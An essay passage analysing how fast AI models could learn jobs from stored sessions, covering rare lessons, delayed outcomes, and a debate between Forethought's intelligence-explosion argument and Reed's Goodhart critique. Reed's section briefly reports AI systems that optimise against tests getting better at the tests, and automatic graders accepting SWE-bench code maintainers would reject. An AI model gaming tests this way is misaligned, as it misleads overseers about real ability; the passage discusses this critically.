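New experience also has to wait for the next model update. Chinese industry representatives quoted by TechNode in 2026 said that the time between updates had shrunk from about three months to between four and six weeks. On that schedule, a session waits two or three weeks on average. If each update also learned everything it could from the sessions so far, only 15% to 21% of the stock of sessions would be new at the next one.

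### The millionth consultant

Patel's doubts about the value of large numbers of copies support the logarithmic curve. He supposed that each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from its work, and that each of the next thousand would learn less. He suspected that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies, similar to the one in pre-training, where each further step of improvement takes many times more computing power. He also noted that companies had expected other advantages, such as feedback from chat users, to be self-reinforcing, but that none had kept a company ahead for long.

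Whether he is right depends on how many rare lessons a job contains. Over a thousand sessions, a lesson that comes up once in a thousand has about a 63% chance of appearing, and one that comes up once in a million has a 0.1% chance. If a job has 100 lessons that come up once in ten sessions, another 100 that come up once in a hundred, and so on, each tenfold increase in experience brings about 100 new lessons, which is the logarithmic curve. If there were three times as many lessons at each tenfold drop in frequency, ten times the experience would roughly triple the number learned, which is close to the square-root curve. If there were ten times as many, lessons would accumulate almost in proportion to experience.

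The reply to Patel is that many jobs involve more kinds of rare situations than consulting does. In AI research or physical repair work, the billionth copy might still come across something important that all the others had missed. Rare situations matter most when a system works alone, because it has to handle them itself, while an assistant can pass them to a person. The same backlog could therefore give an assistant nearly all the available gain but an unsupervised system only part of it.

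The weakness in this reply is that a rare lesson is also rarely useful. In the job with 100 lessons at each level, the once-in-ten lessons account for about 90% of the mistakes, and a model would learn most of them within a few dozen sessions. If every mistake is equally harmful, average performance would barely improve after that, though the model would still be learning. Rare lessons have a large effect on average performance only where a rare mistake is very harmful, as in driving, or where rare situations are so numerous that together they make up much of the work.

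A test of average quality on the release day might show almost the whole year's gain. But a firm that tried to hand over a complete job that day might find that the model still failed at it, and would keep failing until enough unusual cases had come up.

### Work whose results take months

A programmer usually reacts to Composer's work within an hour. The results of a hiring decision, a marketing plan or an experimental drug may take months or years to appear, and until then the record contains no information about the outcome.

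If outcomes arrive *D* months after a session and use doubles every *T* months, the share of the backlog whose outcomes have arrived by release day is 2^(−*D*/*T*). With a six-month delay and use doubling every four months, that share is 35%. The outcomes of the other 65% arrive over the next six months, so a large part of the backlog behaves like flow even though the work behind it is already finished.

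Results from fresh sessions are delayed too. In the worked example, a six-month delay means that after a year the model has learned from 283 units of experience instead of 800. The delay mainly makes the total gain smaller. The first day's share falls only from 69% to 64% on the logarithmic curve, because the delay holds back experience from both before and after release. If results took a full year, everything the model learned in its first year would come from sessions before release, because no fresh session would have shown yet whether the model's own long decisions had worked.

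Running more copies of an AI agent gives a clearer answer when the results arrive, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner. If the sales figures for a marketing campaign take three months and each campaign depends on what was learned from the previous one, four campaigns take a year no matter how many copies are running.

When work takes years to show results, old records have an advantage over any amount of new experience. A property company with twenty years of files knows which purchases turned out well over two decades. An AI agent that starts buying property next month would need twenty years to learn the same thing. Whether a model could learn to buy property from the files depends on what they contain. They probably include the price, the survey and the resale value, but they may leave out how the buyer noticed that the seller was in a hurry.

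### Better algorithms or more time in the world

The arithmetic so far assumes that the model learns from each session about as well as current methods allow. A much better learning method would change the result. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI itself is likely to develop such a method. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. The essay addresses the objection that current methods would need millions of trajectories for every job, which could take decades to collect.

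Its answer is that researchers, by then mostly AI systems, would first develop a learning algorithm inside a data centre, on digital tasks, that needs no more examples than a person does. A learning algorithm transfers well to new tasks, even though a trained network does not. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master both games. The Transformer, a network design invented for text, also works for images, sound and controlling agents. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory. The researchers could also test for transfer during development by tuning a method on coding and maths, then trying it on accounting software or a video game.

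With such an algorithm, collecting the data would be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. Some skills are specific to one person's role, and to learn those the AI would have to follow that person.

In the worked example, a more efficient algorithm makes each session worth more units. Raising the backlog from 100 units to 10,000 raises the first day's share on the logarithmic curve from 69% to 82%, or from 11% to 41% if *u* is 0.01. An algorithm that could learn from messy records, as people do, would also raise *u*. Forethought's argument therefore supports a jump. However, the recordings it relies on would not exist on release day unless the developer had started making them earlier. If the developer recorded for four months before release, all the gains could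 be ready at once, but customers would have to wait if it started afterwards.

Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. It also expects many firms to refuse to share their records, which are often what makes them competitive. It thinks the AI companies could persuade them with very high payments or by training a model that only the firm may use. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

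Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that learning more efficiently from each example won't help with most tasks, because the examples a model would need to practise on do not exist. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate, raise money or run a company, but it has hardly any step-by-step records of people doing these things. Training on this writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have posted online is the work itself.

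Reed also doubts that a company could generate the missing data in a simulator. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and he expects AI systems that improve themselves against tests to get better at the tests. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Some information also exists only once real customers make choices, so a simulator could not predict what people will pay for something nobody has offered them. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, where he plans his strategy for weeks and his plans fall apart within minutes of meeting other players.

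Reed applies the same reasoning to learning on the job. An AI that learned fast enough could be deployed knowing little and learn the rest as it worked. But he doubts that anyone could build such a learner in isolation, because its designers would lack a varied set of real problems to tell good learning algorithms from bad ones. Forethought's proposed tests only partly address this, since accounting software and video games are still digital tasks with clear results.

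Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and calls the one about missing data partly a guess. That claim is also weaker for a backlog of agent sessions than for the internet, because a stored session records every step of a task. The more work agents do before on-the-job learning ships, the less Reed's complaint about commentary applies. But people give agents work that agents can already do, so the backlog has the least data on the new abilities that would be most valuable. Old sessions contain a huge amount of programming and very little closing of business deals, because no agent was good enough for anyone to trust it with a deal.

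The two essays disagree about how many months or years AI would take to learn most jobs, but neither expects it to learn them from existing records. Forethought says AI companies would at first lack data on how to do most real-world work, and its fastest plan includes four months of recording. Four months would be too short for any job whose important results take longer to appear. Recording a thousand people from January to April would capture 300 years of work, but it would miss any results that appeared later in the year.
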